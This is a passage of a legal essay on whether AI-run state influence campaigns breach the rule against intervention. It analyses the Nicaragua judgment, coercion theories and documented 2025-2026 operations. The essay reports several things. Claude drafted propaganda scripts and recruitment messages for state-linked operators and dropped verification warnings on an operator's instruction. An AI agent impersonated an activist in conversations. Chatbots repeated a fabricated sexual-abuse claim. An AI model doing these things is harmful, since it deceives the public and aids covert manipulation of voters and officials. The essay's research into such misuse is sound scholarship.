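# When AI-driven persuasion by one state becomes unlawful intervention in another

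## The rule against intervention and the campaigns it may cover

The non-intervention rule in international law forbids states from intervening coercively in matters that another state may decide freely. The disputes that shaped the rule mostly concerned soldiers, weapons and money for rebels. States also run influence campaigns, which are organised efforts to change what people in other countries believe or do. AI systems can now do much of the work in these campaigns, including the writing and the conversations with individual voters. Whether such a campaign can break the rule is an open question, largely because no treaty or court has defined coercion.

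Suppose that, six weeks before a general election in state B, state A's intelligence service starts running several thousand AI personas. These are social media accounts with invented names and life stories, and a language model writes everything they post. The service uses them to argue with B's voters, at length and in the local idiom, for the candidate A prefers. The operation involves no threats, payments or tampering with voting machines.

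A court could call this unlawful intervention only if it found that the election is a matter B may decide freely (part of B's reserved domain, or *domaine réservé*), that A's method was coercive, and that running the accounts was legally A's own conduct (attribution). The first finding is easy. Attribution looks easy only because the example names the operator, whereas real operators try hard to hide their identity. The main dispute is over coercion.

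### Where the rule comes from

The non-intervention rule is part of customary international law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding, without the need for a treaty. Some regional treaties also contain the rule, including the Charter of the Organization of American States. The UN Charter does not expressly state it as a duty between states. Its only clause that mentions intervention, Article 2(7), restricts the UN itself.

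The leading account of the rule comes from the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua complained that the United States had mined its harbours and had armed and paid the contras, rebels fighting the Sandinista government. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation that excluded certain disputes arising under multilateral treaties, and the judges applied it by eleven votes to four. They therefore could not rule on breaches of the UN Charter and had to work out what customary international law alone required. This is probably the main reason the judgment covers the customary rule so fully.

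A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law permits or requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* is a short history of how the Commission, an expert body that reports to the UN General Assembly, worked on the method for identifying custom from 2012 to 2018. The Commission's sixteen conclusions are annexed to the General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), a resolution in which the Assembly took note of them. Practice includes words as well as physical acts. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any minimum time. A court may look for evidence of legal conviction in public statements, government legal opinions, diplomatic letters and the judgments of national courts.

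Silence can also count as acceptance, provided that a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government that does not know about the personas in a covert campaign is not in a position to react, so its silence does not count as acceptance.

States intervene in each other's affairs fairly often, which makes it hard to derive a ban on intervention from what they do. The Court replied that practice need not be perfect, as long as states generally comply and treat departures as breaches. The judges then looked at how governments had justified supporting opposition movements abroad. American officials had at times cited a country's ideology, level of armament or the direction of its foreign policy, but as reasons of policy, without claiming a new legal right. Before the Court, the United States relied on collective self-defence, which confirmed the ban on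 force because it appealed to an accepted exception to it.

The same reasoning applies to a government that runs fake accounts and denies it. A government that denies a campaign is not claiming a right to run it, so even many such campaigns would not by themselves create a custom that permits them. That could change if states began to admit the campaigns and defend them as lawful, and if other states came to agree.

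### The 1970 Declaration

The text closest to a written version of the rule is the *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations*, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 24 October 1970. Under the Commission's conclusions, a resolution cannot create custom by itself but can be evidence of it. The Court used the Declaration as evidence, inferring legal conviction, "with all due caution", from states' consent to the text. It also contrasted the Declaration with a 1965 declaration on intervention, which the United States had voted for while calling it "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". The United States made no such statement about the 1970 principles.

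Under the Declaration, no state may use economic, political or any other measures to coerce another into "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights". States also may not finance or incite armed or subversive activities aimed at violently overthrowing another state's regime. More broadly, the Declaration provides that every state has the right to choose its political system "without interference in any form by another State".

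Taken alone, that last sentence would make the personas unlawful, along with much ordinary diplomacy. A's lawyers would point out that the Declaration mentions propaganda only once, in the part on the use of force, where states accept a duty to refrain from propaganda for wars of aggression. The part on intervention has no equivalent. B's lawyers would answer that the phrase "any other type of measures" leaves the means open, so the omission proves little. Both readings are fair, and the Court's 1986 formula narrowed the dispute without ending it.

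### The elements of the test

That formula appears in paragraph 205 of the judgment. The Court said that a prohibited intervention must bear on matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. These choices must remain free, so another state acts unlawfully if it applies "methods of coercion" to them. The Court called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention and said it is particularly obvious where a state uses force, either directly or by supporting armed groups.

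The judges also set out to define only those aspects of the principle that seemed relevant to the dispute before them, which was about armed rebels. They gave no general definition of coercion and had no reason to consider a campaign consisting entirely of speech.

Governments have since repeated the formula many times, most recently when explaining how they apply international law to cyber operations. *Prohibition of intervention*, a page by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects these statements, known as national positions. Canada (2022) lists two conditions, interference in the reserved domain and coercive effects. The Czech Republic (2024) also lists two and adds that the rule does not reach individuals or private groups unless their conduct is attributable to a state. The African Union (2024) takes the same view of attribution. It applies the rule to any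 instrument a state may use, including "instruments of information", and Brazil (2021) applies it whatever the medium. On these readings, a campaign run mostly by AI, with messages written by a language model, faces the same test as one that a state runs with leaflets and a radio transmitter.

The rule binds only states, so a campaign must be attributable to one. If a group of enthusiasts in A built the personas on their own initiative, A would not have intervened in B, however large the effect on the vote. Separate tests determine how much direction from A would change that.

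### Why elections satisfy the first element so easily

Elections are among the clearest examples of matters within a state's reserved domain. Brazil places them at the core of a state's internal affairs, and the Czech Republic lists the conduct of elections, court proceedings and lawmaking as examples of internal affairs. Estonia (2021) includes elections among the national democratic processes that the rule protects. Australia (2020) gives manipulating an electoral system to alter the results as an example of a breach. All four statements are in the CCDCOE collection.

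The reserved domain covers only matters on which international law leaves a state some discretion, and it shrinks as states accept new obligations. In 1986 the Court considered whether Nicaragua had accepted such an obligation on elections. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua's government of breaking solemn commitments to its own people and to the Organization of American States, including commitments on how it governed. The Court agreed that a state can bind itself by treaty on a domestic question such as holding free elections, but found that Nicaragua had given only a political pledge. Even a legal commitment would have been owed to the Organization, which alone could have monitored it, and could never have justified force. The Court also held that a state breaks no customary rule by adopting a particular doctrine, so it did not matter that Congress saw Nicaragua heading towards a communist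 dictatorship.

B may well have duties about how it holds elections, for example under human rights treaties, and A might have grounds to complain if B ignored them, but the choice of who governs remains B's.

The reserved-domain element therefore does little to distinguish lawful influence from unlawful intervention. An ambassador's newspaper article, a foreign president's endorsement, a state broadcaster's hostile documentary, the AI personas and a cyberattack on the vote count all bear on the same protected choice. Nearly everyone would call the article lawful and the cyberattack unlawful, but the reserved domain cannot explain the difference.

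A dispute between Ecuador and Mexico illustrates the point without involving AI. The Republic of Ecuador's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024) is mainly about Jorge Glas, a former vice-president with corruption convictions whom Mexico sheltered in its embassy in Quito. In it, Ecuador also complains of statements by Mexico's president that questioned the legitimacy of Ecuador's 2023 elections. Ecuador had expelled the Mexican ambassador over these statements and called them an interference in its internal affairs. The application invokes the principle of non-intervention, among other rules. Mexico has its own case over the police raid on the embassy. El Imparcial's *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional* (2026) reported that case as still under way in November.

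A presidential election clearly falls within Ecuador's reserved domain, so Ecuador easily meets that element. "Interference" is a broader term than "intervention", though. A president who publicly says, under his own name, that a neighbour's election was tainted has interfered in some ordinary sense, but it is hard to see what he has compelled anyone to do. Canada, Denmark and the Czech Republic expressly place criticism and persuasion outside the rule against intervention.

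### What the Court decided about the contras

The Court applied this test in 1986, when it found by twelve votes to three that the United States had broken the non-intervention rule by training, arming, equipping, financing and supplying the contras. It called the support, which included money and intelligence as well as weapons, a clear breach.

The judges found that the United States supported the contras in order to coerce Nicaragua's government on matters it was free to decide, and that the contras themselves meant to overthrow that government. They held that any state backing armed bands in order to coerce another state intervenes there if the bands seek to overthrow its government, whether or not the sponsor shares that aim.

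The International Court of Justice found that the evidence did not show the United States controlled the contras closely enough to be responsible for everything they did. It did hold the United States responsible for its own support of them. B could make a similar argument if A had merely paid a private firm to run the personas, since the payment would be A's conduct whoever controlled the accounts. The analogy is limited because the contras were an armed force trying to bring down a government, and a firm that argues with voters has no comparable purpose unless the arguing is itself coercive.

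The prohibition did not cover humanitarian aid, provided the donor gave it without discrimination to all in need and not just to the contras and their dependants.

The Court held, in one sentence and without giving reasons, that it could not regard the United States' economic pressure on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. The United States had stopped its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's counsel conceded that some of these steps were lawful on their own but argued that together they amounted to a systematic violation. The embargo was still unlawful because it broke a treaty of friendship and commerce that the two countries had signed in 1956.

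This part of the judgment makes B's case harder. A much stronger state adopted measures that cost a small economy a great deal, in order to change the smaller state's policies, and these did not count as coercion. A complaint about AI personas would also need the accumulation argument, because each message alone is a remark that any person may make to any other, so the complaint has to be about the mass of them. However, the judges confined themselves to the action "here complained of" and gave no reasons, so a later court would have plenty of room to distinguish the case. It could do so on the ground of secrecy, since Nicaragua knew who was cutting its sugar quota.

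The Court did hold the United States responsible for one publication, but under humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, rather than the rule against intervention. The CIA had produced a manual on psychological operations for the contras, which advised them to "neutralize" selected judges, police officers and security officials. The Court found that publishing it encouraged the contras to violate humanitarian law. The people who issued the manual knew of allegations that the contras were already behaving in this way, which made further violations foreseeable, and the Court based its finding on this.

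### Between a breach of sovereignty and a use of force

Intervention falls in the middle of a rough scale of gravity. The Court never set out this scale explicitly, but it can be inferred from how the judges classified the American acts. Unauthorised flights over Nicaragua infringed its territorial sovereignty, and that finding did not depend on coercion. Funding the contras was an intervention but not in itself a use of force. Arming and training them was both. One act can break several rules at once, and the aid to the contras as a whole broke the rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force.

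National positions in the CCDCOE collection follow the same order. The Czech Republic says coercion distinguishes an intervention from a mere violation of sovereignty. Austria (2024) adds that a cyber activity too mild to count as intervention may still violate sovereignty, though states disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a remote operation can break.

A's personas are clearly not a use of force. They also involve no trespass of the kind an overflight does, because the servers can be in A and the accounts on a platform in a third country. Unlawful intervention is therefore the most serious breach that B could plausibly allege, and B would have to show that its voters or government faced more than a large number of arguments.

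## How states now use AI in influence campaigns

Most of the campaigns that investigators documented in 2025 and 2026 were more ordinary than state A's AI personas. People chose the aim and the talking points, and used an AI model to write, translate or program.

Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what users ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic traced four of the nine to governments, state institutions or state media: two to Russia, one to Iran and one to the United Arab Emirates. The other five involved commercial firms, domestic political operators and an exiled opposition group. AI companies often catch a campaign early but lose sight of it once the text leaves their platforms.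 Researchers who study social media can find the posts but have to work out who made them.

### Planning and choosing an audience

Iran provides the clearest example of AI being used to plan influence campaigns. Anthropic banned three accounts whose users worked in or for state propaganda bodies, among them the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which has cultural attachés abroad. The users had Claude draft campaign plans, doctrine manuals, invented personas and databases of targets, including foreign officials and Iranian opposition figures. One user wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The Organization's papers set out a nine-part programme of influence work abroad and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

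Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed programme office. Most of the evidence on cost is likewise an estimate of the staff that AI replaced, and no one has published a campaign's budgets from before and after it began using AI. The plans are also useful to lawyers because they record what the operators wanted to achieve.

Planning can also happen without AI, or after a model refuses to help. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic arrived with templates and standing instructions, which suggests that most of the planning was done offline. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused, though the same user also had it edit status reports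 on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI called the Chinese effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", and MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) mentions thousands of fake accounts. The effort evidently still needed substantial resources despite access to a chatbot.

The next stage is choosing whom to address. The most detailed case is a commercial platform that an Istanbul technology company built with Claude and sold for use in Malaysian politics. It combined census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to sort voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive divisions. Anthropic did not identify a foreign government among the customers, but a government could buy such a service as easily as a political party could.

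AI also makes it easy to tell different audiences different things. A French advertising agency used Claude to rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites.

Some campaigns target a small number of officials and institutions. An operator whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. The operator also used Claude to write testimony on Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, under instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates. A legal test limited to influence on voters would miss such campaigns.

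### Writing, translating and faking video

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, the Moldovan arm of a Russian state news agency, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them, so one story seemed to have several independent sources. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025.

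Anthropic found that three related accounts used Claude as a sub-editor. In each, one person supplied material and the model returned finished copy faster than that person could have produced it alone. One contractor produced articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service. A state-media employee wrote screen captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air. In an operation tied to Russian state media, the model marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

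The Central African campaign shows how AI can hide a foreign author. Anthropic linked the operator to an influence branch of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation. The operator used Claude to turn Russian talking points into scripts that passed as the work of a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It refused to name real people as militants, which would have drawn security action against them, so the operator used anonymous sources instead.

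AI's share of the work can be small even in an elaborate campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank with an address in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the institute, mostly in English, and told it to remove signs that the writers were Russian. The institute's articles came from elsewhere. OpenAI checked 36 and found that 34 were copies of existing work, some credited to the wrong author. One text on the site referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated.

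AI has probably changed the video in influence campaigns more than the text. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used the faces of real influencers, some of them Canadian, with AI voices and edited lip movements. The scripts, many of them AI-written, pushed divisive content about the trade war between the United States and Canada. From 7 August 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million views. Steel concluded that the operators were almost certainly outside North America, but their location does not show that a state ran the campaign.

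### Fake accounts and the problem of spread

Software can now create and run accounts in numbers that used to require a staff. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand accounts. The Emirati operator ran around 300 fake influencer accounts, whose main value, according to internal papers, was that they appeared independent. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose users invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of users, probably in China, who took up American arguments about AI.

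Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and running a thousand accounts does not in itself bring an audience. The material had its widest genuine reach when state media carried it on FM radio, shortwave, satellite and television. AI made the scripts cheaper to produce, but the stations already had their audiences.

Operators without a broadcaster have to reach people through someone else's audience. In one case they did this by fooling journalists, and in another they used chatbots.

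### The campaign for a revolt in Iran

On 23 June 2025, during its twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. The strikes lasted from about 11:17 to 12:18 local time. At 12:05, an account on X posted an AI-generated video that appeared to show a bomb hitting the prison gate. Several international news outlets published it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake.

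In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced the account to a network of more than 50 fake profiles. They work mainly at Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that studies digital threats to civil society. The profiles were all created in 2023, but 99.5 per cent of their posts appeared after January 2025. From 12:36 on the day of the strike, the profiles posted messages that urged the people of Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and said the area was safe.

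The prison video was part of a longer campaign. Earlier in the war, the network had urged Iranians to withdraw cash from ATMs and to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies each evening. It also faked BBC Persian reports. In August it circulated an AI-made song in which three real Iranian singers, all jailed over the 2022 protests, appeared to call for revolution. When a water shortage followed the war, the accounts began posting about it.

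Fittarelli and colleagues could not say for certain who ran the network. They thought it was most likely an Israeli government agency or a contractor under its close supervision, and that the United States was possible but less likely. Their main reason was timing, because an operator who posts a finished fake during an air strike probably knew that the strike was coming.

The campaign had little visible success. Its calls to free the prisoners drew almost no genuine engagement, apart from one post with 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, and no crowd came to the prison. Some of the balcony videos got between 20,000 and 60,000 views, well above the network's usual numbers, but the accounts had placed posts in large X groups and may have paid for promotion.

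This campaign is the closest of those here to the contras case, because its operators openly called for the overthrow of a government. But it is a poor test of whether persuasion alone can be unlawful. If Israel did run the network, Iran's main complaint would be about the bombs, and a court could treat the posts as part of an armed attack without deciding whether they would be unlawful on their own.

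### The Talarico video

The American case involved no force. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an account on X posted a video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate. In it, a man claiming to be a former pupil falsely accused Talarico of sexual abuse. The video was probably AI-generated. Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, reports in *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) that the real man whose identity the account had taken says he is not the person on screen.

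The account that posted the video was about a month old. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, reports that fifteen bots shared the video at once and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. The video had more than 850,000 views in the first day, before X suspended the original account, according to Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika, a social network analysis company, and other researchers attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that specialises in fake whistleblowers. The group had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

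Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation when asked about the story, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NewsGuard found that the AI Overview above Google's search results also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the matter.

A chatbot that searches the web depends on what others have published, and in the first hours after a fabrication appears, it may find only the fabrication. Researchers call this lack of other sources a data void. A quick official denial would help fill it, but DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened before the vote.

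Estimates of how often chatbots repeat state propaganda vary, partly because the tests used different questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested subjects with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard audit, put typical users' questions about known pro-Kremlin falsehoods to Claude, which repeated the false claim 15 per cent of the time. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia and did better than search engines, though AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots therefore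 seem fairly safe on well-known falsehoods and much weaker on new or obscure ones, including fakes released in the last weeks of a campaign.

Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 deliberately targeted the chatbots and thinks it may have benefited from them without intending to. This matters legally because, even if Russia is responsible for the video, the answers came from American companies' products, and a court would have to decide whether that further spread counts as part of what Russia did.

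### Live conversation and AI swarms

The persona campaign in the example depends on conversation, and there is little public evidence of AI being used this way. In the best-documented case, the operators worked for an exiled opposition movement, the People's Mojahedin of Iran. They had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. They also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Because the movement is private, the case shows what the method can do but is not evidence that states use it.

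The closest state-linked case involved recruitment. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude over several days to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies in real time. Anthropic thought, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator wanted to buy information, but an official in state A could use the same technique to argue with a voter in state B without knowing the voter's language.

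Warnings about "AI swarms" concern large groups of AI agents, each with a lasting identity, that coordinate with one another and adjust their messages as people respond, with little human direction. Investigators have seen parts of this. The Mojahedin's operators shared one agent platform, and each workspace on it kept its own long-term memory of banned words, approved sources and rules for running accounts. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing every session, and the people using it did not need to know one another. In Bangladesh, one man had a program that wrote fake news in fixed batches and another that queued videos months ahead.

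In both cases people still decided the message, and a committee reviewed the Mojahedin's output. None of the nine cases involved agents that agreed on tactics among themselves or built a false consensus by reacting to one another and to the public, so that kind of coordination remains a projection.

Evidence from hacking makes it plausible that AI agents could run influence campaigns with little human input. Anthropic found groups of agents that broke into several organisations in parallel, for hours or days, with minimal human input. However, progress in hacking may not carry over quickly to influence campaigns, because an agent can tell whether a stolen password works but gets no such clear signal when it tries to change how someone votes.

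### Measuring the result

Operators track the results they can measure, and AI helps them with reporting. The Malaysian platform had dashboards showing likes and views for each politician it promoted, and a setting for how many artificial views each should receive. One request in support of the sitting prime minister was for a million artificial views. A Russian operator behind the Burke Institute repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarize activity on a dozen Telegram channels.

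Outside investigators often rate campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The highest rating Anthropic gave was Four, for the Central African radio campaign.

| Campaign | Operator, as investigators judged | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Russian state-directed | Category Four; daily broadcasts | Anthropic |
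| Sputnik Moldova and related outlets | Staff and contractors of Russian state media | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post; some text went on air | Anthropic |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Iranian state-aligned | Category Three | Anthropic |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Linked to Emirati officials | Category Three | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute | Users in Russia | Low Category Three; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most Telegram channels | OpenAI |
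| Calls for revolt in Iran | Most likely Israel or a contractor | 46,000 views for one call to free prisoners | Fittarelli and colleagues |
| Talarico video | Storm-1516, Russia-linked | More than 850,000 views in a day | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Trade-war videos aimed at Canadians | Unidentified, outside North America | 22.1 million views | Steel |

These figures are not comparable, and the largest need the most care. The Canadian total averages about 6,900 views a video. View counts can also be inflated. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's finding that Russian operators used many bots to raise the counts on fabricated posts before the US midterms. A high count may therefore reflect the operator's own activity.

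Even an accurate view count doesn't measure whether a campaign changed anyone's opinion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but cautions that their effect on public opinion remains in question. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, went further, judging that AI had almost certainly increased the speed, scale and effectiveness of Iranian operations in the first half of 2026. The threat reports support the claims about speed and scale much better than the claim about effectiveness. If the law required proof that a campaign changed votes, none of the cases in the table would meet that requirement.

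The record may also understate what successful campaigns achieve. A company that bans an operator during planning ends the campaign before it reaches an audience, and a state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no trace with any AI company. The low reach of the campaigns that investigators caught is therefore weak evidence about the reach of those they missed.

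## When persuasion becomes coercion

Lawyers agree that a state coerces its neighbour if it invades, threatens to invade or pays rebels there, but not if it only tries to convince its neighbour. State A's AI personas fall between these cases, so classifying them requires some idea of what coercion is. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, argues that lawyers use the word for two things that work differently, which he calls coercion-as-extortion and coercion-as-control.

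### Extortion and control

In coercion-as-extortion, state A makes a demand about something state B may decide freely and threatens to harm B if it refuses. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies put thirteen demands to Qatar, including that it close the broadcaster Al Jazeera and scale down its ties with Iran, and they disrupted its flights and trade. The harm had nothing to do with television or Iran, but under this model it only has to make refusal so harmful that B's leaders might change their minds. The leaders must therefore know about the demand and the threat, since neither can influence them otherwise.

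Lawyers disagree about how much harm is enough for coercion, though force clearly is. Milanovic would also count harm that violates B's legal rights and lawful measures with very severe effects, such as cutting off aid to a country that depends on it. He supports including lawful measures by pointing to blackmail. Telling a woman that her husband is having an affair is lawful, and so is asking the husband for money, but many legal systems punish someone who threatens to tell her unless he pays.

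On this view, A could turn its persona campaign into extortion without changing the posts. A's ambassador would only have to tell B's president that the accounts will keep attacking her until she drops a trade agreement. The posts would then be the threatened harm, and a court would ask whether that harm was severe enough, without having to decide whether arguing with voters is itself coercive.

Hacking a vote count does not fit the model of coercion as extortion. Suppose state A's hackers alter the totals in state B's election computers so that the wrong candidate wins. A has demanded nothing and threatened nobody. B's officials announce the false result in good faith, and the operation works best if nobody in B ever finds out. Governments that have published national positions still treat this kind of tampering as a clear breach of the rule against intervention, so coercion must include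 something besides extortion.

Milanovic's second model, coercion-as-control, covers this case. A acts directly on a matter in B's reserved domain and takes away B's ability to decide it. This requires no demand or threat, and B need not know what is happening. A police officer who handcuffs a man coerces him in the same sense, even without asking him for anything. The model also explains why lawyers have long treated it as intervention to fund rebels in another country, or to recognise a breakaway region as a state before it qualifies, whether or not any demand comes with it.

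Under the extortion model, A's personas are lawful because they threaten nobody. That reason does not help A under the control model, and B can ask why changing voters' minds before a vote is not intervention if changing their ballots afterwards is. Milanovic does not equate the two, and holds that control is not just a stronger form of influence. But he accepts that a disinformation campaign could in principle severely damage a state's control of its political system, and he calls this a difficult case because nobody can measure the effect reliably. He also leaves open whether secretly funding a political party or media outlet in another country counts as intervention.

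### The case for leaving persuasion out

The best-known statement that persuasion is not coercion comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which nineteen experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The manual does not bind states, but legal advisers use it widely, according to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page.

Rule 66 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) forbids a state to intervene, including by cyber means, in another's internal or external affairs. The commentary describes coercion as an act designed to deprive another state of its freedom of choice. It distinguishes coercion from persuasion, criticism, public diplomacy and propaganda, which influence a state's voluntary actions without compelling them, or seek no action from it at all.

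Four years earlier, the first manual had suggested the opposite, listing the spread of false news to manipulate public opinion on the eve of an election as an example of intervention. A third edition might settle the matter, but none has appeared. In August 2026, Just Security's author page *Marko Milanovic* still described the project as ongoing and named Milanovic as one of its two general editors.

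Marco Roscini argues in *International Law and the Principle of Non-Intervention* (2024) that deception is not coercion. A government that gives in to a threat acts against its own wishes, whereas a deceived government or voter comes to want what the deceiver wanted and acts on that wish freely.

Jens David Ohlin also distinguishes deception from coercion. In *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* (2017), he found that international law offers little in the way of a complete theory of coercion. He later wrote that the Russians had certainly used deception to influence the American vote, but that "deception is not the same thing as coercion". Lipovský quotes that line and disagrees with it in *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations* (2024). For Ohlin, the coercion requirement concerns the method a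 state uses, so a non-coercive method does not become coercive because of its result.

Treaty law supports him. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deals with fraud in one article and with coercion in two others. A state that another has tricked into a treaty may choose to invoke the fraud, whereas consent obtained by coercion has no legal effect. If deception were a form of coercion, the article on fraud would have little purpose.

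The vote-count hack is a problem for the view that deception never coerces, because B's election officials are deceived too. They read a false number and announce it of their own accord, so on this view the hack seems lawful. Wheatley (2019) gives the best reply in *Regulating the Frontiers of Hybrid-Warfare*, describing the election commission as a mere instrument in the hackers' hands. The voters have already made the choice, so the officials have none to make, and the hackers replace the voters' choice with their own. Propaganda, by contrast, influences a choice that the voters have yet to make.

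### Deception as fraud on free choice

In *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention*, a 2020 paper for the Hoover Institution, Gary Corn argues that a state can break the rule against intervention without compulsion or threats, by measures calculated and likely to take an independent decision away from another state. He takes the rule's purpose to be protecting a state's free will over its own affairs. He thinks lawyers give too much weight to the International Court of Justice's 1986 remark that coercion is the "very essence" of intervention, because that case was about armed rebels.

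Corn then looks at how domestic law treats lies. In English law, "larceny by trick" goes back at least to 1779: a thief who tricks an owner into handing over a horse has stolen it, because the fraud invalidates the owner's consent. A burglar who lies his way into a house counts as having broken in. American law on human trafficking treats fraud as an alternative to force. Corn concludes that deception can substitute for coercion because both defeat free will, and that states can use this common principle to interpret the rule against intervention. For elections, he proposes a strong presumption that covert deception aimed at voters is unlawful.

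He also cites the American indictment of thirteen Russians and three Russian organisations over the 2016 election. It charged them with conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the Federal Election Commission, the Justice Department and the State Department, which enforce rules on disclosing foreign involvement. The indictment is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the charge concerned what the defendants hid from government agencies, and prosecutors did not have to show that any voter had lost the power to choose.

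A more general problem with Corn's analogies is that some laws list deception separately from coercion. International law defines trafficking as recruiting people by force "or other forms of coercion", by abduction, by fraud or by deception. Australia in 2018 described foreign interference as including covert, deceptive and coercive activities. Lawmakers who want to forbid deception can name it, but the customary rule names only coercion. Corn replies that "coercion" has always been a poor label for what the rule protects. He may be right, but that is closer to an argument for improving the law than to a description of it. He acknowledges that lawyers have not settled how to identify general principles of this kind, and most of his examples are American.

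Other writers reach a similar result by different routes. Björnstjern Baade, in *Fake News and International Law* (2018), argues that a state's deliberate lies can fall under the rule against intervention. Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined the term "soft power", says that all persuasion involves some selective framing, but that extreme deception destroys voluntariness and so becomes a kind of coercion. That seems true of some lies told to one person, such as a false message that her child is in hospital. It is much harder to say when a campaign aimed at millions of people, most of whom also get information from other sources, becomes deceptive enough to be coercive.

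Even Michael Schmitt, who edited the 2017 manual, sees room for argument. Lipovský quotes his view that Russian trolls, by posing as Americans in 2016, arguably deprived voters of freedom of choice, because people who did not know who was speaking could not fairly weigh what they heard. If Schmitt is right, propaganda that is generally lawful may become unlawful when the speaker is disguised.

### Coercion of the mind

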